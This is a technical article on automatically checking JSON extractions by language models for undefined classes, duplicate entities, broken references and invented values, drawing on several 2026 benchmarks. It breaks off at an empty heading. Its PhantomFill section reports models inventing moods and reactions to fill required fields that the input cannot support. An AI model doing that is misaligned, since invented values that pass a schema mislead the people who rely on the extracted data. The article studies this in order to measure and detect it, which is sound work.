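# Automated consistency checks on structured outputs from language models: undefined classes, duplicates and broken references

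## Structured output and the errors a program can look for

Structured output is text that a language model writes in a fixed machine-readable form, usually JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), so that other software can use it directly. Companies and researchers have models turn invoices, scientific papers and software requirements into JSON. A short program can find some of the mistakes in the results without using any facts about the subject. It can detect that a record belongs to a category nobody defined, that one company appears under two entries, or that a link points to an entry that does not exist. The program misses mistakes that do not show in the form of the output.

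### The parts of a structured output

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, lists four simple kinds of value (strings of text, numbers, true or false, and null) and two containers. An object, in curly brackets, holds pairs of a name and a value, such as `"name": "Norvik"`. An array, in square brackets, holds values in order. Objects and arrays can sit inside one another, so JSON can represent a list of companies with several facts about each.

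A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values an output must have, which JSON itself does not specify. For example, a schema can require every company entry to have a name and the name to be text. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for a common schema language, defines a validator as a process that tests whether an input fits the schema. Under the draft, a validator's rules may depend only on the schema and the input, so it cannot look up whether a company exists. The term is also used more broadly for any deterministic program that tests an output against stated rules, whether or not the rules come from a schema. Each report of a broken rule is called a flag.

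Many structured outputs describe things, called entities, and the relationships between them. Each entity belongs to a class, such as Person or Company. Each relationship has a type, a source entity and a target entity. The order matters because it shows, for example, which company bought the other. An ontology is a formal list of the classes and relationship types in a domain, with rules on how they combine. For example, a rule might allow only a person to found a company.

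People ask models for structured output mainly to save reading. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) ranks data extraction from documents among the most common uses of language models, with invoices and medical records as typical cases. Models can also extract a knowledge graph, which is a network of entities and relationships that a user can query. Older systems built these graphs in separate steps, first recognising names, then matching them to known entities and classifying relations. According to *LEC-KG* (2026), errors in an early step spread to the later ones, and each new domain needed annotated training data. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) cites surveys in which language models reduce the need for such data. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated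 materials* (Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert needs thirty to ninety minutes to extract the relevant data from one article on materials for fusion reactors, while the paper's system needs a few minutes. The system's ontology has 14 classes, 13 kinds of link between entities and 25 kinds of attached value, so a model has many opportunities to produce output that the ontology doesn't allow.

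Software design supplies another use. Engineers draw class diagrams, in which boxes stand for the things a program must handle and lines for the relationships between them. Giannouris and Ananiadou (2025), in *NOMAD*, split the drawing of such a diagram among several model calls, one of which merges boxes and lines into a single JSON object. They represent each relationship as a triple of source, target and type, the same three parts that a knowledge graph uses. (The boxes go by the name "classes" in this field, though they play the part of entities.)

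### An example with four errors

A small invented case shows these parts together. A model receives the following text:

> Norvik bought Halden Labs in 2021. Halden Labs was founded by Ida Berg and makes the H2 sensor.

The instructions permit the classes Person, Company and Product. They permit the relationship types acquired (from a Company to a Company), founded (from a Person to a Company) and makes (from a Company to a Product). The model returns this:

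```json
{
  "entities": [
    {"id": "e1", "name": "Norvik", "class": "Company"},
    {"id": "e2", "name": "Halden Labs", "class": "Startup"},
    {"id": "e3", "name": "Ida Berg", "class": "Person"},
    {"id": "e4", "name": "Halden Laboratories", "class": "Company"},
    {"id": "e5", "name": "H2 sensor", "class": "Product"}
  ],
  "relationships": [
    {"id": "r1", "type": "acquired", "source": "e4", "target": "e1", "year": 2021},
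    {"id": "r2", "type": "founded", "source": "e3", "target": "e2"},
    {"id": "r3", "type": "makes", "source": "e2", "target": "e7"}
  ]
}
```

Entity e2 has an undefined class, Startup, which is not on the list. The same company appears again as e4 under a slightly different name, which makes a duplicate. Because the acquisition is linked to e4 and the founder to e2, a search for the founder of either company in the 2021 deal finds nobody. Relationship r3 has a dangling endpoint, because its target is e7 and the output contains no e7. The sensor is in the output as e5, but no relationship refers to it. *Coherence by Construction* (Fahim and Hossain, 2026), which works with a JSON format for graphs of cyberattacks, attributes such broken references to the load a direct approach puts on the generator, which has to assign identifiers and keep track of them while it also decides on the content.

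The remaining error is r1, in which Halden Laboratories acquires Norvik. In the text, Norvik acquires Halden Laboratories. r1 breaks no rule because `acquired` is a permitted type, both endpoints exist, and both are companies. All of this would also be true with source and target swapped, so these rules cannot detect a reversed acquisition. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) makes the general point that a property is not checked if the schema does not declare it.

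Reversed relationships are not rare, at least in older models. Giannouris and Ananiadou had GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, draw the class diagram of a sample database with 21 classes, and scored its relationships against a reference. The score was 0.52 out of 1 when source, target and type all had to match, and 0.88 when any link between the right two classes counted, whatever its type or direction. The model mostly linked the right classes but often got the type or direction of the link wrong, even though every diagram in the study was syntactically correct.

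### Well-formed, consistent, true

An output is well-formed if it follows the grammar of JSON, with every bracket closed and every comma in place. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel standard, calls such a text "conforming". The Norvik output is well-formed, but many absurd outputs would be too, because the grammar doesn't restrict content. Bray's standard also recommends but does not require that names within one object be unique. If e2 had the field "class" twice, once with Startup and once with Company, many programs would silently keep the last value, and others would reject the object.

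An output is internally consistent if it breaks none of the stated rules, and a program can test this with the output and the rules alone. The Norvik output fails on three counts. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of the use of such rules. It asked models to look for mistakes in the settings files of server software. The model's JSON reply had a yes-or-no field for whether the file contained errors, a list of faulty settings and a list of reasons. Both lists had to be empty if the answer was no. Otherwise, both needed entries, the lists had to be the same length, and no setting could appear twice. Checking these rules requires no knowledge of servers, and a reply that broke one led to a new query.

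An output is true if it matches the facts. In extraction work, people usually check outputs against the source text instead, which is convenient but doesn't catch errors in the source. If the text about Norvik had the year wrong, "2021" would be false even though it was extracted faithfully.

The third property is much harder to test than the second. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments into XML, a structured format that predates JSON. Fewer than 3% of the outputs had syntax errors and fewer than 5% broke the schema, and in both cases the system reran the model on the judgment until the output passed. To check the free text for invented issues and facts, the researchers would have needed a second language model, which might also invent things. They could check citations more rigorously, because a program can search the judgment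 for a statute's number and year.

Output can also pass a consistency check and be false, or fail one and be true. In an example from Singh and colleagues, speakers at a meeting about a new product put the target market at 15 to 35 years, and a model returned 25 to 35. The field and type were right, so only a comparison with the transcript exposes the error. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) treats validator acceptance and correctness as "separate outcomes" for a similar reason. Its validators can test whether a proposed dictionary form exists, but an existing form can still be wrong for the sentence. "Saw", for example, is in the dictionary both as a tool and as the past tense of "see". Fahim and Hossain built a generator that cannot emit a relationship with a dangling endpoint, and proved that every relationship in its simulated attacks goes back to an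 event in the simulation. They warn that even this proof guarantees nothing about how closely the graphs resemble real attacks.

Conversely, an inconsistent item may be true. Halden Labs might well be a startup in the ordinary sense of the word, even though Startup is not a permitted class. A flag on e2 is evidence that the item breaks a rule, but it doesn't show whether the item is false.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, classifies invalid JSON, schema violations, self-contradictions and wrong answers that fit the schema separately because they need different remedies. Retrying helps when the JSON does not parse, but it does not correct a wrong answer that parses. Constrained decoding, in which the software blocks any token that would break the schema, does not correct such an answer either.

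### Fabricated and inconsistent items

The difference between fabricated and inconsistent items matters for automatic checks, though people often call everything a model gets wrong a "hallucination". An item is fabricated if the source gives no basis for it, and inconsistent if it breaks a rule or clashes with another item. *LEC-KG* lists false triples and a lack of structural consistency as separate problems of model-built graphs, and either can occur without the other.

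*Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of pure fabrication. The model had to design a system for a shop that sells and rents out films, and the description mentioned that the shop orders a film when it is not available. The model added a Supplier and a RestockOrder, neither of which appears in the description. Both sound sensible, and a validator that checks only the finished design cannot detect that they were invented. In another run, the model planned a link that allowed many order lines per product type, then wrote code that allowed only one. Comparing the plan with the code is enough to find this contradiction.

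Even human readers seem to find mismatches between the model's plan and its code easier to judge than departures from the original description. Two annotators separately reviewed 40 of the model's reasoning records, and their agreement score was 94% on the mismatches and 80% on the departures. Deciding whether a text supports a class takes interpretation, because a text that says a shop orders films may imply a supplier without mentioning one.

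Suppose the model had added a sixth entity to the Norvik output, a company named Halden Chemicals, and a relationship in which Norvik acquired it. Both additions would be fabricated, but neither would break a rule. Relationship r3 breaks a rule but isn't fabricated, because the text does say that Halden Labs makes the H2 sensor and only the identifier is wrong. Relationship r1 is false even though it is neither fabricated nor inconsistent. Both companies and the sale are in the text, but r1 reverses which company acquired the other.

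### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Judging a check requires knowing whether each item is wrong and whether the check flagged it. The table sorts the eight items of the Norvik output into the four possible combinations, using a validator that tests whether each class is on the list, whether two entities have the same name and whether every endpoint exists. The table assumes that the validator treats "Labs" and "Laboratories" as the same word, and it counts the later entry of a duplicate pair as the wrong one.

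| | Item is wrong | Item is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Caught error: e2, e4, r3 | False alarm: none |
| Not flagged | Missed error: r1 | Correct pass: e1, e3, e5, r2 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong items that the check flags:

catch rate = caught errors / (caught errors + missed errors) = 3/4

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags:

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes) = 0/4

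The catch rate and the false alarm rate depend on the rules as much as on the model. If the program compares names letter by letter, it no longer detects that e2 and e4 are the same company, and the catch rate drops to 2/4. If it also tests whether each relationship joins the right classes, it flags r2, because founded must point to a Company and e2 is a Startup. Ida Berg did found Halden Labs, so the error is in e2 and the flag on r2 is a false alarm, which raises that rate to 1/4 without catching r1. Eight items are too few for an estimate, and measured catch rates come from much larger sets of outputs with known errors.

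Lian and colleagues give real examples of a missed error and a false alarm from a language model used as a checker. In one file, a setting had the value STRICT_I8, which was not among the options listed in the file, and the model accepted it. In another, an error rate of 0.01 was correct on the software's scale of 0 to 1, but the description suggested a scale of 0 to 100, and the model reported a mistake. A deterministic program would have caught the invalid setting by comparing it with the listed options, but it could also raise a false alarm if its rule were copied from a misleading description.

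The table does not cover omissions. If the model had left out Ida Berg and r2, the output would contain no item to flag, and neither rate would change. Rahmanian and colleagues record an omission of this kind in a design for tables made up of rows and columns, where the model planned a Row and a Cell but no Column. A validator can detect an omission only if a rule requires the missing item.

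## Valid JSON and correct values

Software that receives structured output usually parses the text into objects and arrays, then validates them against a schema. Constrained decoding applies the schema earlier, while the model is generating the output. All three methods control only the form of the output. Current models rarely get the form wrong when the source text is short, but they still return many wrong values.

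### Parsing and schema validation

JSON that parses is well-formed, but it may not fit a schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* made this distinction in August 2024, when the company added a schema-based mode alongside its older "JSON mode", which ensures valid JSON but not any particular fields. Parsing failures are now uncommon. On short texts, Singh and colleagues found that 19 of 21 models produced unparseable output less than 2% of the time, and six never did. The worst model, GPT-OSS 20B, produced unparseable output in 13.2% of cases.

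Schema validation also tests which fields are present, what type each value has and whether it is on a closed list. A schema for the Norvik task could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["entities", "relationships"],
  "properties": {
    "entities": {"type": "array", "items": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["id", "name", "class"],
      "properties": {
        "id": {"type": "string"},
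        "name": {"type": "string"},
        "class": {"enum": ["Person", "Company", "Product"]}}}},
    "relationships": {"type": "array", "items": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["id", "type", "source", "target"],
      "properties": {
        "id": {"type": "string"},
        "type": {"enum": ["acquired", "founded", "makes"]},
        "source": {"type": "string"},
        "target": {"type": "string"},
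        "year": {"type": "integer"}}}}
  }
}
```

The keyword `enum` introduces a closed list of values. The Norvik output fails this schema because Startup is not on the list of classes. If the model had written Company instead, the output would pass despite its other three errors.

### What JSON Schema cannot express

Relationship r3, whose target e7 does not exist, would pass because the schema requires only that `target` is a string. The rule a developer wants is that every source and target equals the `id` of some entity in the other list, and JSON Schema has no keyword for that. The omission follows from the design. In the draft standard by Dusseault and colleagues, a validator evaluates each part of the schema independently at each place where it applies, so it doesn't have to remember what it saw elsewhere in the document. Most keywords need no context, which makes validation possible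 "without I/O or querying data elsewhere in the same JSON instance". A dangling endpoint shows up only when a program does query data elsewhere. (JSON Schema does have a keyword called `$ref`, but it points from one piece of a schema to another, not from one piece of data to another.)

The keyword `uniqueItems` has a similar limit. It forbids repeated items in an array, but it compares whole items, so it cannot check identifiers alone. Under the draft's definition, two objects are equal only if all their properties are equal. The documentation of Ajv, a JSON Schema validator, includes a failing example in which an array holds two objects with the same fields and values in a different order. If the model had given both Halden Labs and Ida Berg the identifier e2, `uniqueItems` would accept the two entities because they differ in name and class. Every relationship that mentions e2 would then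 be ambiguous.

json-everything, a collection of JSON software, defines an extension keyword, `uniqueKeys`, that names the fields whose values must not repeat. Under the draft, schema authors should not expect support for such keywords unless it is documented for the validator they use. A schema made up only of unknown keywords counts as an empty schema, which accepts everything. A developer who relies on `uniqueKeys` with the wrong validator may therefore get no check and no warning.

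Standard JSON Schema could express both rules if a developer knew every possible identifier in advance and wrote a separate condition for each, such as "if any relationship points to e7, the entity list must contain e7". This is clumsy, and in extraction the number of entities is unknown until the model has read the text. Developers normally write a few lines of code instead to look up each endpoint in the entity list. Many use Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a schema and runs custom rules. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, notes that Pydantic rules that compare several fields have no counterpart in JSON Schema, so constrained decoding cannot enforce them.

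### Constrained decoding and what providers promise

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers constrain this process. The provider first compiles the schema into a grammar, for example a finite-state automaton, which tracks the current position in the output and what may follow. At every step, the software rules out the tokens that the grammar does not permit, and the model chooses among the rest. In the Norvik task, the grammar permits only tokens that begin Person, Company or Product after `"class": "`, so the model cannot write Startup there. It permits any string after `"target": "`, so the model can write e7.

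The three largest providers describe their structured output modes in similar terms. Google's *Structured outputs* offers responses that follow the developer's schema. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* says developers need not worry about missing required fields or invented `enum` values, but warns that the output can still contain mistakes. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees parseable output with the right types and fields, with three exceptions. A refusal for safety reasons takes precedence over the schema. Output that reaches its length limit may break off in the middle. The model may also change the capitalisation of an `enum` value, typically in a word after a space, which matters for class names. A case-sensitive validator would flag "Software Company" as undefined if the list has "Software company". Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values.

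None of these modes can enforce a rule that JSON Schema cannot express, and in practice they enforce less. For arrays, OpenAI supports only a minimum and a maximum number of items, and Anthropic supports only a minimum of 0 or 1. Neither company lists `uniqueItems` as supported, or the keyword needed to set one condition per identifier. Entities also cannot be stored in an object under their identifiers, which would prevent duplicates, because both companies require the schema to name every permitted field in advance. Unique identifiers and valid endpoints therefore need a separate check even when the provider guarantees that the output matches the schema.

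### Why outputs fail a schema

In Verma's study from October 2026, nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions about Wikipedia passages and company finances without constrained decoding. They first listed the entities with identifiers, then collected facts about them and finally answered. The prompt contained the schema for each step. Pydantic validated each reply, and if validation failed, the program sent the error back to the model for up to three further attempts. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed, and Verma assigned each failure one main cause.

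| Main cause of failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a Markdown code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length limit exceeded | 263 | 23.4% |
| Value breaks a required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Schema returned instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on a closed list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Invalid JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

A code fence is a pair of marker lines that chat programs use to display code, and a strict parser rejects those lines. Values outside a closed list, which correspond to undefined classes, were the main cause of only eight failures.

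The overall failure rate of 28.2% is not very informative, because 878 of the failures came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed 66.1% of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.5%. Even models with similar rates failed for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o all failed between 13% and 16% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini mostly broke the pattern for identifiers, Sonnet exceeded length limits and GPT-4o returned the schema itself.

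One error can also hide another. When Verma removed the code fences and validated the contents again, only 48.0% passed. Most of the rest exceeded a length limit, which the original error message had not reported because the parser had stopped at the fence.

Some of these failures resulted from strict rules and do not show that the answer was wrong. One pattern required identifiers to start with a letter, so it rejected `888_7th_avenue`, a faithful identifier for an entity whose name was a street address. Sonnet 4.6 wrote several answers of 417 to 500 characters where the limit was 400. When Verma validated all 178 stored outputs again, unchanged, with higher limits, the number of failures fell from 28 to 10. The study did not test whether any of the answers were correct.

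Constrained decoding should prevent the code fences and stray prose. Lengths would still need checking, because Anthropic's mode rejects schemas that contain length limits.

### Schemas that providers reject

ExtractBench, published in February 2026, compared the two approaches on harder material, using 35 PDF documents that included credit agreements, research papers, résumés and company filings. People prepared the reference answers by hand. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic extracted data from every document, first with the schema in the prompt and then with the provider's structured mode. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 in the first round to 77 in the second, even though 40 of the 103 first-round failures were stray commas or JSON that broke off early, which constrained decoding seemed likely to reduce.

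Most of that drop came from the résumé schema. With this schema in the prompt, the models produced 26 valid outputs out of 42. In structured mode they produced none, because all three providers rejected the schema. On the other four schemas, the models produced 81 valid outputs out of 168 with the schema in the prompt and 77 in structured mode. Providers' structured modes support only part of JSON Schema and limit how complex a schema may be. These limits don't apply to a schema in a prompt, which the model reads as text.

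Where providers did accept the schema, structured mode made the extracted values more accurate for some documents and less accurate for others. GPT-5 got 86.9% of the fields in credit agreements right with the schema in the prompt, but 70.0% in structured mode. On research papers, which need long lists of citations, structured mode raised its accuracy from 0% to 32.3%, and that of GPT-5.2 from 6.2% to 51.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement may distract from the document and leaves a model no way to skip a difficult part, but they did not test this explanation, and it does not fit the gains on research papers. For company filings, whose schema has 369 fields, no model produced valid output in either mode.

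Some of the rejections may be out of date, because Anthropic announced support for more complex schemas in a 4 February 2026 update to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). But its current documentation still lists an error for schemas that are too complex to compile, and the company does not accept recursive schemas, in which an object can contain objects of its own kind. A user complains in *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Google warns of rejecting "very large or deeply nested schemas" without stating a threshold.

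### Outputs that pass with wrong values

The Structured Output Benchmark of April 2026 measures form and content on the same outputs. It has 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 209 about scanned or complex PDF pages and 115 about recorded meetings. Singh and colleagues call these sources text, image and audio, but they gave the models transcripts of the pages and recordings, so the scores don't depend on how well a model processes images or audio. Each question came with a schema and a reference answer that people wrote and Gemini 2.5 Flash cross-checked.

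Two of the seven measures matter most here:

pass rate = outputs that parse and fit the schema / all outputs

value accuracy = reference fields that the output matches exactly / all reference fields

Value accuracy is averaged over all outputs, with more weight on complex schemas. An output that fails the schema scores zero.

One question asks whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. The answer has six fields: two names, two nationalities, a yes-or-no value and a short explanation. Writing "United States" where the reference has "American" lowers a model's score to 5/6, or 83%. Listing the directors in the opposite order lowers it to at most 2/6, because both names and both nationalities are then in the wrong fields.

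The best value accuracy was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. On text, 19 of the 21 models had a pass rate above 94%. Only two did on images and 8 of 20 on audio, though most still passed at least 80% of the time. A high pass rate also did not imply high value accuracy, as these five models show:

| Model | Text: pass rate | Text: value accuracy | Audio: pass rate | Audio: value accuracy |
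|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 86.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3% | 82.2% | 86.0% | 23.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 99.1% | 77.4% | 99.1% | 15.2% |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 96.5% | 15.6% |

On text, GLM-4.7 ranked first for correct values but only sixteenth for passing the schema, while Schematron-8B ranked third for passing and nineteenth for values. On audio, Nemotron tied for first on passing but was third from last on values, so a developer who chose an audio model by its pass rate could have picked one of the least accurate. Choosing by pass rate would have worked better for text and images. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate on text and ranked third for values, and Gemma 4 31B led on both measures for images. Even so, the pass rate is a poor guide to whether a whole record is right. GPT-5.4's answers passed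 the schema on 99.9% of the text questions but fully matched the reference on only 48.6%.

Value accuracy probably understates how many values are acceptable, since it gives no credit for a synonym or a different order. Singh and colleagues also report a softer score based on shared words, on which the audio leader reaches 46.4%. That score overstates how many are acceptable, because it gives partial credit to wrong answers. For example, a model returned "25 to 35" for a meeting in which the target market was "15 to 35 years", and that answer would score 0.57 out of 1. The share of usable values lies between the two scores.

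There are also two possible conflicts of interest. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, the company behind Interfaze-Beta, which ranks fifth for values on text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cross-checked the reference answers, ranks first on audio. Either could affect the models' ranking, but neither explains the gap between valid JSON and correct values, which appears in all 21 models.

Constrained decoding did little to close the gap. In a test of three models on the meeting transcripts, it raised the pass rate of two Gemini models by almost 10 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 6. Value accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points.

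### Required fields and invented values

A schema can also cause errors. Suppose the developer in the Norvik example makes `year` a required field of every relationship. The text gives a year for the acquisition but not for the founding of Halden Labs. When the field was optional, the model could omit it, and the gap was visible. Now validation rejects the output if the founding has no year but accepts it if the model fills in 2015, which the text doesn't support. Under constrained decoding, the model cannot write that the text gives no year, because the grammar permits only an integer in that position.

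*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how often models invent a value in this situation. The main experiment used social media posts that showed, for example, 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not the text of any reply. Each of 13 models had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know from the input. The question stayed the same across three answer formats: prose, a schema where every field also accepted "insufficient evidence" or null, and a schema with required fields that accepted neither. The table gives the share of answers with invented content for six of the models, in at least 40 trials per format.

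| Model | Prose | Schema with escape | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of the format is clearest in GPT-5.5. In prose, it almost always pointed out that there were no replies to read, but with required fields it always made up a reaction, even though the schema was only in the prompt and not enforced. Haiku 4.5 received the same prompt and always replied in prose that it could not fill in the fields honestly. That is the better answer, but a program that expects JSON treats it as a failure. The format made little difference for Sonnet 4.6 and most of the small open models, which also invented reactions in prose.

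Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. In a second experiment, the input was a support ticket for a phone call with no transcript. GPT-5.5 filled the required `enum` for the customer's mood with an invented value in all 20 trials, often inferring frustration from the ticket's high priority. It never invented the required quotation, because that field was free text and it could write that no quote was available. When the transcript was present, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly.

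Adding an escape value worked for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but failed for Sonnet 4.6 and all nine open models. Usman also ran five of the open models under constrained decoding with the escape value permitted. None used it for the mood, the themes or the sample reaction. Two occasionally used it for a fourth field, the level of controversy, after inventing values for the other three. Instructions did not reliably help either. In a small test with required fields, GPT-5.5's rate of invented values stayed at 100% even when it was told not to infer the mood.

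Providers' rules encourage developers to make fields required. OpenAI accepts only schemas in which every field is required, and suggests allowing null where a value may be missing. Anthropic permits optional fields but advises making fields required where possible, because each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. It also caps fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null, at 16 per request. Adding an "unknown" entry to an `enum` allows for a missing value without counting towards that cap. A validator can then count the unknowns, but it cannot count invented values that fit the schema.

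### Newer models

None of these four studies includes the most recent models in Anthropic's documentation, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, so their exact rates describe somewhat older systems. Newer models did not consistently do better in these studies. In Verma's study, the three GPT-5.6 models failed the schema in 3.5% to 5.3% of attempts, compared with 16.0% for GPT-4o. However, Claude Sonnet 5 failed more often than Sonnet 4.6 on the Wikipedia questions (21.6% compared with 15.7%), mostly because it had started to use code fences.

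Within OpenAI's series, values have improved less than form. Singh and colleagues measured value accuracy on text at 81.1% for GPT-4.1, 79.5% for GPT-5 and 82.5% for GPT-5.4. They turned reasoning off or set it to its minimum, as is common in bulk extraction, so newer models might do better when they reason before answering.

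## Undefined classes and dangling relationship endpoints

An undefined class and a dangling endpoint are the same kind of mistake, because in both cases the output uses a name that nobody declared. A validator can check entities and relationships for these names the same way a compiler checks code for undeclared variables.

### Collecting names and looking them up

The program makes a first pass through the data to collect every declared name, taking classes and relationship types from the ontology and identifiers from the output's entity list. On a second pass, it looks up every use of a name.

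```
# Pass 1: collect the declared names
classes  = all class names in the ontology
types    = all relationship types in the ontology
class_of = empty table
for each entity e:
    class_of[e.id] = e.class

# Pass 2: look up every use
for each entity e:
    if e.class is not in classes:     flag e, "undefined class"
for each relationship r:
    if r.type is not in types:        flag r, "undefined type"
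    if r.source is not in class_of:   flag r, "dangling source"
    if r.target is not in class_of:   flag r, "dangling target"
```

A single pass would wrongly flag any relationship that comes before the entity it mentions. The table also requires every identifier to be unique. If two entities share one, the later entry overwrites the earlier one.

The program makes one lookup per entity and three per relationship. With hash tables, a lookup takes about the same time however long the list is, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the output. An output with 1,000 entities and 5,000 relationships needs 16,000 lookups, while searching the entity list from the top for every endpoint could need 10 million comparisons.

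The Norvik output needs 14 lookups, and two of them fail. The program flags e2 because its class, Startup, is not in the ontology, and r3 because no entity has the identifier e7. The program does not flag the duplicate entry for Halden Labs or the reversed acquisition, because every name in them is declared.

Fairly recent models still use undeclared names. Attarwala, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a set of class diagrams and 115 requirements to write as formal constraints. A constraint refers to a related object by following a named link in the diagram. One requirement was that employees must start as managers after their hire date. A model looked up the hire date through a link called `employee`, but the link in the diagram is called `manager`. A person could easily overlook this error because the constraint was syntactically valid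 and the name was plausible, but a program can find it trivially.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5 made 11 errors of this kind and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 10. When the prompt told the models to write out the diagram as a graph first, GPT-5 made 4 and Sonnet made 9. Across all models, accuracy fell from 76.9% for constraints that needed no link to 6.3% for those that needed three in a row, although few constraints needed that many.

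### When one fault affects several items

A test of endpoint classes raises a false alarm on r2, because `founded` must point to a Company and e2 is a Startup. Passing r2 would be no better, because the rules don't specify whether a Startup counts as a Company. A validator that passed r2 would also pass a relationship in which Ida Berg founded a sensor, if the sensor's class were undefined.

A third verdict, "unknown", avoids both mistakes. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) uses it in checks on models that query knowledge graphs. The endpoint class check returns "unknown" when a value has no type, and queries that use unsupported constructs get the same verdict. A validator for extracted data can treat an undefined class as a missing one and also return "unknown".

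r3 is also marked "unknown", since its source is e2 and its target does not exist. One wrong word in e2 leaves the endpoint classes of two relationships undecided. If a developer changes Startup to Company and runs the validator again, r2 passes, and the only remaining problem is the missing e7. Keeping "unknown" separate from the flags makes the original fault easier to find, because otherwise an entity with one bad class and fifty relationships could produce 51 flags.

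### Subclasses and permitted endpoints

Most ontologies arrange their classes in a hierarchy. If the Norvik ontology listed Startup as a subclass of Company, e2 would be correct, and r2 would pass provided the validator checked parent classes as well as the stated one. SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a language published by the web standards organisation W3C for validating knowledge graphs, defines an entity's types as its stated classes plus all the classes above them. A program can list every class's ancestors in advance, so that each later test is still a single lookup.

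In *LLM4Schema.org*, Dang, Pham and colleagues passed information down the hierarchy instead. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe web pages in Schema.org, a vocabulary of 806 classes and 1,476 properties that search engines read. Their validator copies each class's properties to its subclasses. Schema.org permits a `name` for every Thing, and a Recipe is a Thing, so a Recipe may have a `name`.

The rule for endpoint classes has a compact form in *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026):

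type(s) ∈ domain(p) and type(o) ∈ range(p)

Here s is the source, p is the relationship type and o is the target. The domain is the set of classes permitted as a source, and the range is the set of classes permitted as a target. For `founded`, the domain is Person and the range is Company.

This rule catches some reversed relationships. If a model writes that Halden Labs founded Ida Berg, both endpoints have the wrong class. *Ranked by the Matcher* (2026) describes a system for reports on cyberattacks. The system checks the two classes against a table of permitted pairs and can swap the source and target when the model has reversed them. The rule still misses r1 because both of its endpoints are companies.

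### Link counts, cycles and unconnected entities

Other rules limit how many links an entity may have, which SHACL expresses as minimum and maximum counts. *PolicyKG* (2026), which translates institutional policies into SHACL, turns "students must register before classes begin" into a rule that every student needs at least one registration link. It turns a prohibition into a maximum count of zero.

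Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, apply several link rules to records of appeals by online sellers. A model turns each record into a graph that links evidence to the checks a reviewer made, those checks to factors, and the factors to a decision. Every factor needs at least one check, every check needs evidence, and each check may support only one factor. Links may run only between permitted layers, so the validator catches a link from a decision back to a factor.

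A minimum count can reveal an omission. If every Product needs a maker, the validator flags the H2 sensor (e5), because the relationship that should point to it points to e7. The sensor entity is correct, but the flag leads the developer to the broken relationship. However, a model can satisfy a minimum by inventing a link, which is the same weakness that required fields have.

Some relationships must not form a cycle. For example, a claim in an argument should not support itself through a chain of other claims, and the validator in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* checks for this. One method is to repeatedly remove every entity that has no incoming link of the relevant type, along with its outgoing links. If some entities can never be removed, there is a cycle. The running time again grows in proportion to the number of entities and links. The shortest cycle is an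 entity linked to itself, which *Ranked by the Matcher* rejects outright.

A ban on cycles could expose r1 only if the output also contained the correct acquisition, because Norvik and Halden Laboratories would then each own the other. The flag would not show which of the two relationships was wrong.

To find unconnected entities, the program takes all identifiers and removes those that appear as a source or target. In the Norvik output, this leaves e5. An unconnected entity is weak evidence of an error, because a text can mention a company without relating it to anything. A warning therefore fits better than a violation, and SHACL lets rule writers choose between the two.

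### A checker written as logic rules

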